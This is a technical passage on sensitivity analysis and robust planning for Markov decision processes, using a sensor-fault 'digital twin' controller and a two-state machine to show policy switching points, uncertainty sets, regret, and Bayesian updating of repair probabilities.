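A more useful test is to find the value at which the policy switches. The designer changes one entry, keeps the others fixed, and solves the model again until the best action changes in at least one state. Halving the interval each time locates the switching point to three decimal places in about ten solutions, each of which takes Najafi and Mirzaei's solver 0.05 seconds.

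These are the switching points for the entries that matter most in the digital twin:

| Entry | In the table | Policy switches |
|---|---|---|
| Repair probability, down-weight sensor A | 0.60 | Below 0.44 |
| Repair probability, down-weight sensor B | 0.60 | Above 0.81 |
| Repair probability, re-identify the plant | 0.70 | Never |
| Repair probability, correct the bias | 0.80 | Never |
| Reward, down-weight sensor A | +0.7 | Below 0.6 |
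| Reward, down-weight sensor B | +0.6 | Above 0.7 |
| Reward, filter a noisy sensor | +0.4 | Above 0.80 |
| Reward, re-identify the plant | +0.9 | Below −5.7 or above 6.6 |
| Reward, correct the bias | +0.8 | Below −4.1 or above 9.7 |

The rewards for the noisy-sensor repairs need to be accurate to about 0.1, while the reward for re-identifying the plant could be wrong by more than 5 without changing the policy. The controller would still choose that repair at a large penalty, because otherwise the plant's surrogate would stay wrong for about 11 steps.

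The upper limits come from a different state, drift. If re-identifying the plant earned more than 6.6, the controller would stop correcting drift, because drift has a 12% chance per step of turning into changed dynamics, where the controller could collect that reward. Someone checking only the changed-dynamics column would miss this change in policy.

"Never" in the table means only that the policy doesn't change. An error may still do harm, so this test has to be run together with the fixed-policy test.

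Changing one entry at a time also misses errors that matter only in combination. Suppose down-weighting sensor A really works 50% of the time and down-weighting sensor B really works 70% of the time. Correcting either entry alone leaves the policy the same, but correcting both makes down-weighting sensor B the better choice.

This weakness is common in health economics, where analysts use similar models to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost. Chan and Maaz (2024), in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry*, cite a review in which 86% of studies varied one parameter at a time but only 45% varied more than one together. Analysts who vary parameters together rarely vary more than two.

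A policy can be tested over a grid of table values, but the number of models to solve grows quickly with the number of entries varied. Testing ten values for each of the five nonzero repair probabilities requires 100,000 models, which would take Najafi and Mirzaei's solver about 83 minutes. Doing the same for the 24 rewards requires 10²⁴ models.

### Tolerance ranges for rewards

For rewards, a designer can calculate the joint limits exactly without a grid. *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is the discounted number of steps the system spends in a state, which doesn't depend on the rewards.

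Their method has three steps:

1. Solve the model with the estimated rewards.
2. For each state and each rival action, calculate c, the value lost by taking the rival action once and then returning to the policy. Also calculate b, the amount by which c changes for each unit of error in an uncertain reward.
3. The policy remains the best as long as c + b × error is at least zero for every rival. With several uncertain rewards, b × error becomes a sum with one term for each.

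The digital twin has four states, each with five alternatives to the policy's action, so there are only 20 conditions to check. Comparing all 1,296 policies is unnecessary because a policy is optimal if changing its action in any one state would not improve it.

If only one reward is uncertain, it can change by −c/b before a given rival becomes better, and the nearest such limit in each direction gives the reward's range. If all the rewards are uncertain, the worst case is that every error favors the same rival, so the joint tolerance is the smallest value, over all rivals, of c divided by the sum of the absolute values of b.

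Tan and Hartman illustrate this with a shop that sells an item for $150. Demand in each period is zero, one or two items with equal probability, and the shop can store three. The owner estimates the cost of placing an order at $40 and the penalty for running out at $100, but isn't sure of either figure. The best policy is to bring the stock up to three whenever it falls below two.

The closest rival skips the order when one item is left and has a c of $0.85. The values of b are −19.6 for the ordering cost and 30 for the penalty, where an error of 1 means 100%. The ordering cost can therefore rise by only about 4% (0.85/19.6) before this rival becomes better, or fall by 46% before another one does. The penalty can fall by 3% or rise without limit. If both can be wrong together, the joint tolerance is about 2% (0.85/(19.6 + 30)), or about 1% if the errors can also vary from one period to the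 next.

The limits show how far the rewards can move before the policy stops being the best one, but not how much the owner would then lose. Here the tolerance is only 2%, yet skipping one order costs the shop $0.85 out of a total value of $858.50.

In the digital twin, the closest alternative to the chosen action is down-weighting sensor B. If each reward can be wrong by a fraction t, the choice reverses when 0.7 × (1 − t) = 0.6 × (1 + t), which gives t = 0.1/1.3, or 7.7%. All 24 rewards can therefore be wrong by up to 7.7%, each in either direction, without changing the policy.

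Tan and Hartman left transition probabilities to future work. Changing a repair probability also changes how long faults last, so the value isn't linear in that probability and the same arithmetic doesn't apply.

### Sampling whole tables

Another approach is to assign each uncertain entry a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a complete table at random and solve the MDP with it. Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal (2017) developed this for medical decisions in *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models*. They say that most MDP-based studies in that field don't examine how much confidence their recommended policies deserve.

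An earlier conference version, *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2015), illustrates the steps with an example in which doctors can switch between three HIV drugs at ten points. The 206 trillion possible treatment sequences are too many to compare under every set of parameters. Chen and colleagues first sampled one parameter at a time, solved the MDP 10,000 times for each, and counted how often the best policy matched the original exactly. These counts rank the parameters by how easily they change the policy.

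They then sampled all the parameters together, solved the MDP another 10,000 times, and calculated how far the original policy fell short of the best one for each sample. A graph called a policy acceptability curve shows how often the shortfall stays within a given tolerance. In the HIV example, the original policy was within 20% of the best in 85% of the samples.

The acceptability curve is more useful than counting policy changes, as the digital twin's two sensor repairs show. Down-weighting sensor B falls 0.4 short of a healthy step at each attempt, and down-weighting sensor A falls 0.3 short. Sensor B is therefore the better choice only if its repair is about a third more reliable. Suppose the designer draws both repair probabilities independently, with every value in a range equally likely, and keeps the original policy:

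| Range for both probabilities | Sensor B is better | Regret above 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 16% of samples | Never |
| 0 to 1 | 37% of samples | 14% of samples |

The regret is calculated for a system that starts with a noisy sensor. With the narrow range, the best policy changes in one sample out of six, but the original policy never loses more than about 0.25 points out of 99. With the wide range, the original policy loses more than a point in one sample out of seven, mostly when sensor A's repair rarely works.

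The answer depends heavily on the range of values, and the designer has no records to base that range on. Chan and Maaz make the same criticism of sampling in health economics, where analysts often choose the distributions arbitrarily. A designer can still learn something by trying several ranges. The important question here is whether the range should include values near zero.

Sampling can also miss rare but serious cases. If 1% of the plausible tables would make the policy fail, 100 random samples will miss all of them 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to reduce that to 5%.

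Bertuccelli and How (2008), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes Using Sigma Point Sampling*, had this difficulty with a machine-repair model barely larger than the two-state machine. They were unsure how often a repaired machine would fail again, and wanted to find the worst-case value. After 1,200 random samples, the worst value they had found was still significantly different from the true worst case. They found the true worst case with five samples placed towards the edges of the distribution.

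A designer can often tell in advance which table in a range is worst for a fixed policy. If nominal is the most valuable state, making a repair less reliable can never help the policy, so the worst table has every repair probability at its lower end. One extra calculation with that table gives the policy's worst-case value over the whole range.

### Treating the entries as symbols

It is also possible to leave the uncertain entries as letters and solve the model with algebra. In the two-state machine, let x be the probability that a reset works and y the probability that a replacement works. By the formula in the first section, the gaps between the healthy and faulty values are:

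- always wait: 1 / 0.19
- always reset: 1.5 / (0.19 + 0.9x)
- always replace: 3 / (0.19 + 0.9y)

The best policy has the smallest gap. Replacing beats resetting when 3/(0.19 + 0.9y) is less than 1.5/(0.19 + 0.9x). Both denominators are positive, so cross-multiplying keeps the inequality the right way round, and it simplifies to y > 2x + 0.211. Comparing each repair with waiting in the same way gives a complete map:

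- **Wait** if x is below 0.106 and y is below 0.422.
- **Replace** if y is above both 0.422 and 2x + 0.211.
- **Reset** in all other cases.

The map contains the switching points from the earlier sections, such as 0.344 for a reset when y is 0.9. It also shows that with x at 0.3, resetting becomes the best action when y drops below 0.811. If every combination of x and y were equally likely, resetting would be best in 81% of them. The designer's estimates, x = 0.3 and y = 0.9, lie near the edge of the 14% where replacing is best.

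Chan and Maaz prove that the cross-multiplying step works for any discounted model of this kind. The value of a fixed policy is one polynomial divided by another, and the denominator is positive, so "policy A is better than policy B" can be written as a polynomial inequality. Their software divides the space of possible parameter values into cells, and within each cell an inequality either holds everywhere or fails everywhere. When they re-analyzed a published cost-effectiveness study, they found the treatment worthwhile over a larger range of parameter values than the original analysis had shown.

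For bigger models, engineers can use a model checker, a program that proves whether a system meets a stated requirement. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the methods. Some tools compute a single formula by removing states one at a time and replacing each with direct links between its neighbors. For one circuit model with about 300,000 states, a formula of 4,640 terms took about 90 seconds to compute. But the formulas can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. The survey includes a small example with n unknowns whose formula needs 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out.

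Other tools check a whole box of values at once, without using the formula. In each state, they use whichever end of an unknown's range is worse. If the requirement still holds, it holds everywhere in the box. If the result is inconclusive, they split the box and check the smaller ones. The method can be too pessimistic when the same unknown appears in several states, because it may use a high value in one state and a low value in another. This doesn't affect the digital twin's repair probabilities, since each one belongs to a single state.

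Performance varies a lot between models. Jansen and colleagues report that, on a small distributed algorithm with one unknown, the box method covered 64% of the possible values within milliseconds but only 2% more in the rest of the hour. An exact algebraic method covered 99% in 15 seconds. On a circuit model with two unknowns, the box method was faster.

Most of these methods start from a fixed policy. Without one, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the traditional approach must introduce an extra unknown for every combination of state and action, which would mean 24 for the digital twin. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* that working without a fixed policy is difficult because different parts of the parameter space can have different best policies, so the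 formula for the best value can change from one part to another.

Chi and colleagues instead fit a simple polynomial to the best value at randomly chosen points, and use a known theorem to decide how many points are enough. For the five repair probabilities and a quadratic polynomial, 1,065 points would guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the fit exceeds its stated margin of error on at most 5% of the space. The digital twin's solver could calculate the values at those points in under a minute. However, they found that a polynomial fitted this way could follow the sampled points too closely and fit poorly elsewhere, so their experiments used a smoother fit that doesn't have the same guarantee.

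A designer can also check symbolically that nominal is the most valuable state. In *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) study when one state is "never worse" than another whatever the unknown probabilities are. They define this by the chance of reaching a target, not by discounted reward. The general question is as hard as the full verification problem, but quick checks settle some cases. For the digital twin, the argument with 90 and 93.1 makes the same check in a few lines.

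### A test plan for the digital twin

Najafi and Mirzaei have published their code, so most of these tests would need only small changes to it.

1. **Give the simulator its own repair table.** At present the planner, the belief update and the simulator all use the same one, so they can never disagree.

2. **Set one repair at a time to zero in the simulator only.** For the controller that sees the true state, the results should be close to these:

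| Repair that never works | Time in a fault state | Planned value from that fault | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-weight sensor A | 6.5% | 99.4 | 87.3 |
| Re-identify the plant | 1.5% | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Correct the bias | 1.2% | 99.7 | 98.3 |

   The time in a fault state, normally 0.4%, is the better measure, since failed attempts still earn rewards.

3. **Repeat this for the POMDP controller, without correcting its belief update.** There is no simple formula for the result, so this is where simulation would add most. The runs should start with a fault already present. In a 20-second run that starts healthy, there is more than a one-in-three chance that no sensor ever becomes noisy.

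4. **Vary the two sensor probabilities together.** They are the only nonzero repair probabilities that compete with each other at close to equal rewards. Eleven values of each, from 0 to 1, make 121 combinations. For each one, the designer should record the value of the original policy and the value of the best policy, since the difference is the regret.

5. **Change the rewards in ways that can alter their order.** Swapping the rewards of the two sensor repairs is one example, and paying only for a healthy system is another. The POMDP controller needs this test most.

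6. **Choose the acceptable loss before running anything.** Suppose the owner will accept a fault 1% of the time. If the controller can see the true state and the other repairs work as assumed, down-weighting sensor A then has to work only about 12% of the time. That is much easier to defend than the 60% in the table.

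## Planning with a range of tables

A designer who can't say exactly how often a repair works may still be able to give a range. Suppose an engineer thinks a reset fixes the two-state machine between 20% and 60% of the time. The best repair changes from replacing the part to resetting at 34.4%, so resetting is best for some tables in the range and replacing is best for others. The designer could pick one number and risk choosing the wrong repair, or plan for the whole range. Planning for the whole range requires deciding what makes a policy good when nobody knows the true table.

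### Three objectives

An uncertainty set is the collection of tables that the planner treats as possible. Write V(π, M) for the value of policy π under table M, and V*(M) for the value of the best policy for that table. There are three common ways to choose a policy:

- **Best worst case:** find each policy's lowest V(π, M) over the set, and pick the policy whose lowest value is highest.
- **Smallest worst-case regret:** find each policy's largest V*(M) − V(π, M), and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.
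- **Best average:** give each table a weight, and pick the policy with the highest weighted average of V(π, M).

These can lead to three different repairs. Suppose technicians can also clean the two-state machine, at a cost of 1 per attempt, and cleaning works between 45% and 65% of the time. Both ranges depend on how corroded the connectors are, so the reset and the cleaning reach their low ends together and their high ends together. A replacement still costs 2 and works 90% of the time. These are the values of a faulty machine if the operator always uses the same repair:

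| Repair | Value at the low ends | Value at the high ends | Average over the range | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2.30 | 6.10 | **4.62** | 2.00 |
| Clean | 3.61 | 5.10 | 4.42 | **1.00** |
| Replace | **4.30** | 4.30 | 4.30 | 1.80 |

Replacing has the best worst case because its success rate isn't in doubt. Resetting has the best average, although it is the worst choice at the low ends. Cleaning isn't the best repair anywhere in the range, but it is never more than 1.00 behind the best one.

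The averages in the table give every point in the range equal weight. If the designer puts half the weight on each extreme instead, resetting averages 4.20, cleaning 4.36 and replacing 4.30, so cleaning becomes the best choice. The other two objectives don't need weights, but they depend on where the designer puts the ends of the range.

### Solving for each objective

A robust MDP is an MDP solved for the best worst case. The usual method changes one term of the Bellman equation, as Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, set out:

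V(s) = max over a of { R(a, s) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible transition rows for action a in state s. Planning for the worst row is like facing an opponent who sees the chosen action and then picks the row with the lowest expected value. Robust value iteration makes repeated passes, as ordinary value iteration does, but solves this small minimization for every state and action on each pass.

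When nominal is the most valuable state, the worst case for a range of repair probabilities is its low end, so the designer can solve an ordinary MDP with every repair probability set to its lowest value. Suppose down-weighting sensor A in the digital twin works between 30% and 90% of the time, and down-weighting sensor B between 50% and 70%. The controller chooses to down-weight sensor A if both probabilities are set to their midpoint of 60%, but sensor B if they are set to their low ends, 30% and 50%.

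The worst-case value is guaranteed only if the true table is in the set. Grand-Clément points out that if the set contains the true table with a given probability, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. A designer who sets the ranges by judgement has no figure for that probability.

Averaging the tables and solving a single MDP can miss the policy with the best average value, because value doesn't rise linearly with repair probability. With half the weight on each extreme, the averaged table gives a reset a 40% chance of working and cleaning a 55% chance. The best policy for that table is to reset, with a forecast value of 4.82. But the average value of resetting across the two extreme tables is only 4.20, which is 0.16 less than that of cleaning.

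Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues call this kind of loss the "value of the stochastic solution" in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*. They also measure the value of perfect information, which is how much the average would rise if the designer knew the true table before choosing a policy. In this example, the designer would then replace at the low ends and reset at the high ends, for an average of 5.20. That is 0.84 more than cleaning earns, so learning the true repair probabilities is worth about five times as much as averaging correctly.

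Steimle and colleagues find the policy with the best average using a branch-and-bound search. The search starts by giving each model its own best policy, because no shared policy can have a higher average. It then requires the models to share actions, adding one at a time, and drops a line of search when the upper bound on its average is no better than the average of a policy already found.

Minimizing regret also requires a search, because each shortfall depends on the best policy for a whole table and the planner can't minimize it one state at a time. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of MDPs. Each MDP represents one condition in the puzzle, each action sets a variable to true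 or false, and a policy with zero regret exists only if all the conditions can hold at once.

This difficulty doesn't affect a controller as small as the digital twin. It has 1,296 policies, so checking them all against 100 candidate tables means solving 129,600 sets of four equations, which a computer can do quickly.

### When one cause drives several entries

The robust Bellman equation lets the opponent choose each row separately. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity because two independent ranges fill a rectangle when plotted against each other. If one physical cause drives the two values, the possible pairs may lie on a line inside that rectangle.

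Suppose a company will install the two-state machine in either a cold hall or a hot one, and the designer doesn't know which. Heat makes breakdowns more common, but it also frees a sticky valve, which makes resets more likely to work. Replacements work 90% of the time in both halls. The last column of the table combines the worst entry from each hall:

| | Cold hall | Hot hall | Worst of each |
|---|---|---|---|
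| Chance of a breakdown per step | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that a reset works | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Value of a faulty machine, always resetting | 4.12 | 4.85 | 2.34 |
| Value of a faulty machine, always replacing | 5.45 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

In the two real halls, resetting is worth at least 4.12 and replacing at least 3.25, so resetting has the better worst case. A planner that assumes rectangularity also allows for a hall that doesn't exist, where resetting is worth only 2.34, so it chooses to replace. This choice lowers the guaranteed value in the real halls by 0.87.

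Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, state that the rectangular set can only lower the worst-case value or leave it the same, because it contains all the original tables and usually some extra ones. The more entries one cause drives in opposite directions, the more impossible combinations the planner has to guard against. If the cause makes every entry worse at once, rectangularity does not lower the worst-case value, because the worst combination can actually occur.

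Treating the ranges as independent can also change the best choice under the regret objective. In the cleaning example, if the two ranges were independent, a reset might work 60% of the time while cleaning worked only 45%. The largest regret from cleaning would then rise from 1.00 to 2.48, and replacing would become the best choice, with a largest regret of 1.80.

A weaker form, s-rectangularity, allows links between different actions in the same state, but not between states. Planners can still solve these models efficiently, though the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best policy takes the first action about 73% of the time and the second otherwise.

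Without any rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The best policy may also depend on the starting state, or need to remember what has happened. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible tables, where a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. One action always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the decision-maker doesn't know which is which.

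With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every time guarantees an expected value of 2.37. Tossing it once and then using what happens to pick the right action from then on guarantees 4.29. A controller that doesn't know which sensor is noisy has a similar problem. A list of one action per state can't include this kind of learning.

### Doubt about wear and doubt about repairs

Worst-case planning doesn't always lead to earlier repairs. It depends on which entries are in doubt.

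Kim (2016), in *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems*, studied mining equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Every 600 operating hours, technicians measure the copper and iron in an oil sample, and the controller updates the probability that the machine has failed. A healthy machine earns 90 per step and has a 3% chance of failing, while a failed one loses 90 per step. Stopping for maintenance costs 450 if the machine is healthy and 1,000 if it has failed. The data behind this model were scarce, and some were poor.

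Kim lets the opponent distort the probabilities by any amount, rather than within a fixed range, but imposes a penalty equal to a weight, θ, times the relative entropy, which measures how far the distorted probabilities are from the original ones. A lower θ means less trust in the model. With this penalty, the most damaging distortion multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(−value/θ) and rescales the results so that they total 1. Suppose one outcome has a 90% chance, and another has a 10% chance and is worth 10 less. With θ = 10, the distortion raises the chance of the worse outcome to 23%.

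The ordinary policy stops the machine when the probability of failure exceeds 87%. With θ = 10, the threshold falls to 74%, so maintenance comes sooner. Kim reports how the threshold changes with θ, but not whether the lower threshold would have earned the mine more money.

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty can also delay a repair. They planned when to rebuild or scrap a turbofan engine, using NASA simulations of 100 engines run to failure. They sorted engine condition into seven states and assumed that each rebuild returns the engine to like-new condition but makes it wear out slightly faster. With more uncertainty about wear, the best policy was to rebuild later and scrap earlier. A rebuild has to pay for itself through future operation, which is now less certain, while the scrap value is guaranteed.

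In both studies, repair always works. Kim proves that never stopping for maintenance can't be the best policy, however little the designer trusts the model. That result doesn't apply to a controller whose repairs might not work.

Suppose the designer of the original two-state machine, without the cleaning option, gives both repairs a success rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. If both rates are 0, resetting forever is worth −5 and replacing forever is worth −20, so waiting forever, which is worth 0, has the best worst case. Waiting also has the smallest worst-case regret when the ranges are independent. Only the average favors a repair, since resetting is worth 4.47 on average if every success rate is equally likely.

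A designer who enters very wide ranges to reflect real uncertainty may get a controller that never repairs anything and so never produces the records needed to narrow those ranges.

### How much caution to use

Robust planning can lower average performance to protect against tables that may never occur. In the cleaning example, replacing the part instead of resetting lowers the average value by 0.32 and raises the worst case by 2.00. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the low ends of the ranges are, which the worst-case objective does not include.

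The usual reply is that the designer can adjust the size of the uncertainty set. A set with one table gives the ordinary policy, and a larger set gives a more cautious one. In Kim's method, the designer adjusts the level of caution through the penalty θ instead.

The turbofan study supports both the objection and the reply. Zhu and colleagues built their plans from the records of five engines and tested them on 50. As they enlarged the set of tables, the average reward first rose slightly above that of the ordinary plan, then fell as the policy became too cautious. The average reward on the test engines was also more likely to reach the predicted value under the robust plans than under the ordinary plan, whose forecasts tended to be too optimistic.

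To choose the size of the set, they built plans from 60% of the training data using sets of different sizes, then kept the size whose plan earned the most reward on the other 40%. Another version used the smallest set whose forecasts held in at least 70% of 30 resampled data sets. As they added training data, the robust policy approached the ordinary one.

This works only if there are records to validate against. One of their formulas sets the radius of the uncertainty set to χ²/(2N), where N is the number of observed transitions from a state and χ² is a constant that depends on the number of states and the desired confidence. With seven states and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.063 after 100 transitions and 0.63 after 10. With no transitions, the formula gives no limit. Anyone who sets a repair table by hand must therefore also choose the size of the set by judgement, until there are repair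 records to narrow it.

### When an averaged table is enough

Planning with many models takes extra work and sometimes makes little difference. Steimle and colleagues tested this on 480 small machine-maintenance problems, each with 5, 10 or 20 models. They created the models by randomly varying one transition matrix, using four levels of variation.

A probability that averages 60% varies between models with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points at the tightest setting, about 15 at the next, and about 35 and 47 at the two loosest. In the problems used for this comparison, the policy from the averaged table did almost as well as the policy that did best on average at the two tighter settings. The gap was larger at the two looser settings, where the choice between the three objectives also mattered more.

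This suggests that a single averaged table will often be good enough if an expert's estimates are typically wrong by about 15 points. But the models varied at random around a central matrix, and the averaged table stayed close to that matrix. If a designer expects a useless repair to work, the central estimate is wrong, and averaging models around it won't correct the mistake.

Even these small problems were hard to solve exactly. The branch-and-bound search solved 409 of the 480 to within 1% of the best value in five minutes each, while two standard optimization methods solved only 50.

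Lutz and colleagues compared policies by regret on a maintenance problem with 18 models. The machine has six levels of wear, from healthy to failed. At each step the operator can wait, service the machine to slow the wear, repair it, or replace it. A repair returns it to healthy 75% of the time, and a replacement always does. The models differ only in the cost of a repair (0.5, 1.7 or 2.9) and the cost of a replacement (a whole number from 1 to 6).

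The smallest worst-case regret any policy achieved was 555, compared with 580 for the policy from the averaged model. The discount factor is 0.999, so these losses accumulate over a horizon of about 1,000 steps. On versions with 51 and 501 levels of wear, the averaged model's policy had a worst-case regret 8% and 6% above the minimum, respectively.

These small gaps don't mean that the policies are equally safe. Lutz and colleagues published all their tables, so it's possible to work out what the policies do. Starting from a healthy machine, both keep servicing it until it shows wear. The averaged-model policy repairs it at the first level of wear. The other policy waits for the second level and then replaces it, so it never relies on a repair. The difference becomes much larger if repairs turn out to be useless:

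| Policy | Worst-case regret if repairs work 75% of the time | Worst-case regret if repairs never work |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at the first level of wear | 580 | about 3,140 |
| Replace at the second level of wear | 555 | about 230 |

All 18 models use the same 75% success rate, so the benchmark tests for mistakes in the costs but not in the repair table. The policy with the smallest regret avoids the useless repair only by luck.

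The paper mainly proposes preparing several policies and choosing between them once the true model is known. Across the benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced the worst-case regret more than adding any later one. In the maintenance problem, two simple policies cut it from 555 to about 300. Both leave a healthy machine alone, but at the first level of wear one repairs it and the other replaces it. This approach suits uncertain costs, because the operator can get a quote before choosing a policy. It is less suited to uncertainty about whether a new repair will work, because the success rate usually becomes clear only after several attempts.

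### Effects missing from every table

None of the three objectives protects against an outcome that has zero probability in every table. Suppose a designer assumes that a needless repair never breaks a healthy system, when it actually does so 2% of the time, and builds an uncertainty set from relative entropy. Relative entropy is the sum of p × ln(p/p̂) over all outcomes, where p̂ is the probability in the designer's table and p is the alternative. If p̂ is zero for an outcome, any positive p makes the sum infinite, so the set contains only the original row, however large its radius.

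The same applies to Kim's penalty and to the turbofan study. The most damaging distortion multiplies the original probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Zhu and colleagues also built ranges by resampling their records, but resampling never produces a transition that the records don't contain. They treat this as an advantage and write that their sets "cannot pop a scenario". The restriction is sensible for wear, because it excludes engines that recover without repair, but it also excludes any side effects of a repair that the designer forgot.

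Shazman and colleagues use a different measure, total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one row of the table into another. With a limit of 2%, the opponent can move 2% of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst state in the model, even if the original table gives that state a probability of zero. This covers the case where a needless repair breaks a healthy system. It also covers outcomes that an engineer could rule out, so it can make the plan too cautious. It can't cover damage that isn't one of the model's states.

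In the digital twin, no range on the repair table can represent a repair that does harm, because ρ can only increase the chance of a return to nominal. To plan for a repair that breaks something, the designer has to add the harmful transition to the model, with its own range, before choosing among the three objectives.

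## Replacing assumed values with repair records

Only repair records can narrow the range of values the designer chooses. Najafi and Mirzaei propose collecting them while the controller runs. After each repair, the controller would observe the next state and update the repair probability by Bayes' rule, so evidence would gradually replace engineering judgment. The update takes one line of arithmetic, but finding out whether a repair worked is much harder.

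### Ten failures in a row

The Beta distribution is often used to describe an uncertain probability, such as the repair probability ρ. It has two parameters, a and b. Its density at ρ is proportional to ρ^(a−1) × (1 − ρ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If a repair succeeds s times and fails f times, the probability of that record is proportional to ρ^s × (1 − ρ)^f. Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + f. The controller therefore adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. The designer's guess sets the initial a and b, and it counts as a + b earlier attempts, of which a succeeded.

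Suppose one designer describes the 0.60 for down-weighting sensor A as Beta(6, 4) and another as Beta(30, 20). Both have a mean of 0.60. The standard deviation is 15 percentage points for the first and 7 for the second, so the second designer is claiming to know much more. The repair then fails ten times in a row:

| Failures so far | Mean from Beta(6, 4) | Mean from Beta(30, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
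| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the entry for sensor B stays at 0.60, the controller should switch to sensor B once the estimate for sensor A falls below 0.44. That takes four failures with the weaker prior and 18 with the stronger one, so under the stronger prior the controller is still down-weighting sensor A after ten failures.

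Setting ρ to the mean of its Beta distribution makes the controller keep trying to repair sensor A for slightly too long. A repair takes 1/ρ attempts on average, and the average of 1/ρ over a Beta distribution is (a + b − 1)/(a − 1), which is always more than 1 divided by the mean. Sensor B is the better choice once repairing sensor A takes more than about 2.25 attempts on average. By that measure, a controller that had to commit permanently to one sensor should choose B after 3 failures with the weaker prior and after 17 with the stronger one.

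A designer can also start from a range. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes *linearly updating intervals*, a method that applies the same arithmetic to each end. With a prior strength of n and k successes in N attempts, an end at p moves to (np + k)/(n + N). A range of 0.45 to 0.75 with a strength of 10 becomes 0.23 to 0.38 after ten failures. A worst-case planner would switch to sensor B after the first failure, when the low end drops below 0.44, to 0.41. The high end stays above 0.44 until the seventh failure. The updated range isn't guaranteed to contain the true probability.

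The designer still has to choose the prior's strength, but *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) lets the designer give a range for that too. When the observed success rate contradicts the prior, the method uses a lower strength, so the data corrects an overconfident guess sooner.

### Repairs the controller never tries

A controller with a weak prior also overreacts to a run of chance failures. Suppose down-weighting sensor A works 60% of the time. A controller that starts from Beta(6, 4) and updates after every attempt will abandon the repair at some point in about one case out of ten, while one that starts from Beta(30, 20) will almost never do so.

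After switching to sensor B, the controller collects no more evidence about sensor A, so the estimate stays too low. The controller would eventually correct an overestimate. In the digital twin, abandoning sensor A by mistake does little harm, since sensor B works equally well.

The problem is worse in the two-state machine, where the designer set the repair probability at 10% for a reset and 40% for a replacement, instead of 30% and 90%. The resulting controller waits forever, so it never logs a repair that could be used to correct those values.

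One deliberate replacement would probably fix this. If the designer's 40% is treated as the mean of a Beta(4, 6) prior, a single success raises the mean to 5/11, or 45%, which is above the 42% threshold where replacing becomes better than waiting. By the designer's figures, the trial has a penalty of 2 and an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.26 = 1.89, for an average loss of 0.11. Waiting forever loses 4.30.

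Not every trial is so cheap. Ganeti is a program that manages clusters of virtual machines, and Ganeti's *Instance auto-repair* documentation ranks its repairs by perceived risk:

- Fixing the storage can lose data if the main copy is faulty and the backup was still recoverable.
- Moving a running machine to another computer can crash it.
- Restarting it on another computer loses whatever it was doing.
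- Reinstalling it can recreate its disks.

An administrator sets the riskiest repair that the software may use, which also permits all less risky repairs. Without this limit, a controller that tried reinstallation to measure its success rate could wipe a machine that only needed a restart. The reward table often omits data loss, so the planner would underestimate the harm from the experiment.

### Deciding whether a repair worked

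Najafi and Mirzaei's proposal depends on observing the state after each repair, but their POMDP controller receives only labels from the HMM, which labels 79% of noisy sensors nominal. If the controller counts every "nominal" label as a success, a repair that never works appears to succeed 79% of the time, and the update raises the estimate above 0.60. A repair that works 60% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time (0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 79%).

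The designer can remove this bias by replacing ρ in Bayes' rule with the chance of a "nominal" label, 0.79 + 0.205ρ. But each label then carries only about an eighth as much information as a clear result, so it would take about 87 labels to match 11 clear results, or more if the HMM's mistakes come in long runs.

The system may also have been healthy before the repair. Under the published rewards, the controller should down-weight sensor A once it estimates a 42% chance of a noisy sensor. Of the repairs it makes at that threshold, 58% are on a healthy system, and nearly all of those look like successes.

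Some faults clear up without help. In the baseline matrix, a noisy sensor has only a 0.3% chance of recovering by itself at each step, which hardly matters if the controller checks the result one step later. If it waits a full second, a useless repair will appear to have worked about 15% of the time. If a repair works with probability ρ and a share u of faults would recover anyway, the observed success rate is ρ + (1 − ρ)u. An observed rate of 66% with u at 15% means ρ is 60%. Estimating u requires records of faults that were left unrepaired, and a controller that repairs every fault immediately doesn't produce any.

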